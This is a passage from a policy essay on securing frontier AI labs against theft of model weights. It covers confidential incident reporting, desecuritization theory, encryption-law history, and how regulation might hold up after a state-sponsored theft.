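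Labs also need to report thefts and near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. There are so few frontier labs that removing names would do little to hide which one was attacked, so labs might instead report break-ins to a regulator in confidence within days and publish an account after they have fixed the weakness. They should have to report even if nobody has been hurt, which the state laws now don't require. METR's August disclosure is a good model for the public account. In it, METR described two attacks that did little damage, called them near misses and explained that they had led it to spend more on security.

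### Money without alarm

A sceptic might accept all this and still doubt that desecuritization will happen, because secure buildings and new chips are expensive and politicians respond to fear. In Sierra Leone, for example, the money went to the ex-fighters whom officials feared.

Events in 2026 partly support the sceptic. Altman made his promise about access on 12 September, after news of the Hugging Face attack had shaken people in the field. A dull report about assurance procedures would not have produced it so quickly. But nothing obliged the company to keep the promise in full. By 16 November it had become four limited pilots, and by early December OpenAI was in a public dispute with one of the assessors over how narrow the assessor's work should be. Protecting weights takes years of steady spending, and a legal duty backed by an inspector and a large fine makes managers spend even in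 years without an alarming attack.

A legislature would still have to pass that duty into law, and the encryption reformers' example is only partly encouraging. They won over a House majority with arguments about lost sales and free speech, but they wanted to remove a burden from companies. A lab security law would add one, and the labs may fight it. Its supporters will probably need to frighten people somewhat, which they can do honestly by describing what a gang could do to a hospital with a stolen model. This doesn't securitize the issue as long as they ask for a law rather than an exemption from the law.

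Hansen also notes that Wæver never wanted to desecuritize everything. He thought some prospects were bad enough that responsible people would securitize to prevent the worst. If legislatures refuse to act while labs remain easy to rob, the case for securitizing lab protection will get stronger.

### After the next theft

A rival state could undo years of calm regulation in a day. If the FBI announced that Chinese officers had copied a leading model, few members of Congress would want to discuss three-year reviews of a standard. Hansen accepts that such a reversal can happen under détente, because the old conflict remains in the background. In early 2011, for example, tension over Hungarian minorities returned when Hungary gave citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, which Slovakia saw as a nationalist act.

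The encryption rules went through such a test 20 months after they took effect. On 13 September 2001, two days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Senator Judd Gregg called for encryption products to include a backdoor for the government. He dropped the idea within weeks. Congress expanded surveillance in many other ways that autumn but left the rules of 2000 alone. By then, banks and online shops depended on strong encryption, and many people would have objected to weakening it. The dispute returned in 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock a terrorist's iPhone, and the two sides argued the matter in court.

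Lab security has no such body of users to defend it, so its supporters would have to rely more on preparation. A rule that assumes capable state attackers from the start can stay in place after one succeeds. The theft would show that the protection was too weak, and the regulator could raise the standard for every lab under its existing powers. If Congress had also created a short-lived, reviewable emergency power in advance, officials could respond lawfully when people were most frightened.

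None of this binds a government determined to declare an emergency. If a stolen model seemed likely to decide a war, most leaders would probably declare one, and some would be right to. But legislators and judges used to seeing evidence about lab security would be better placed to ask for it during the emergency.
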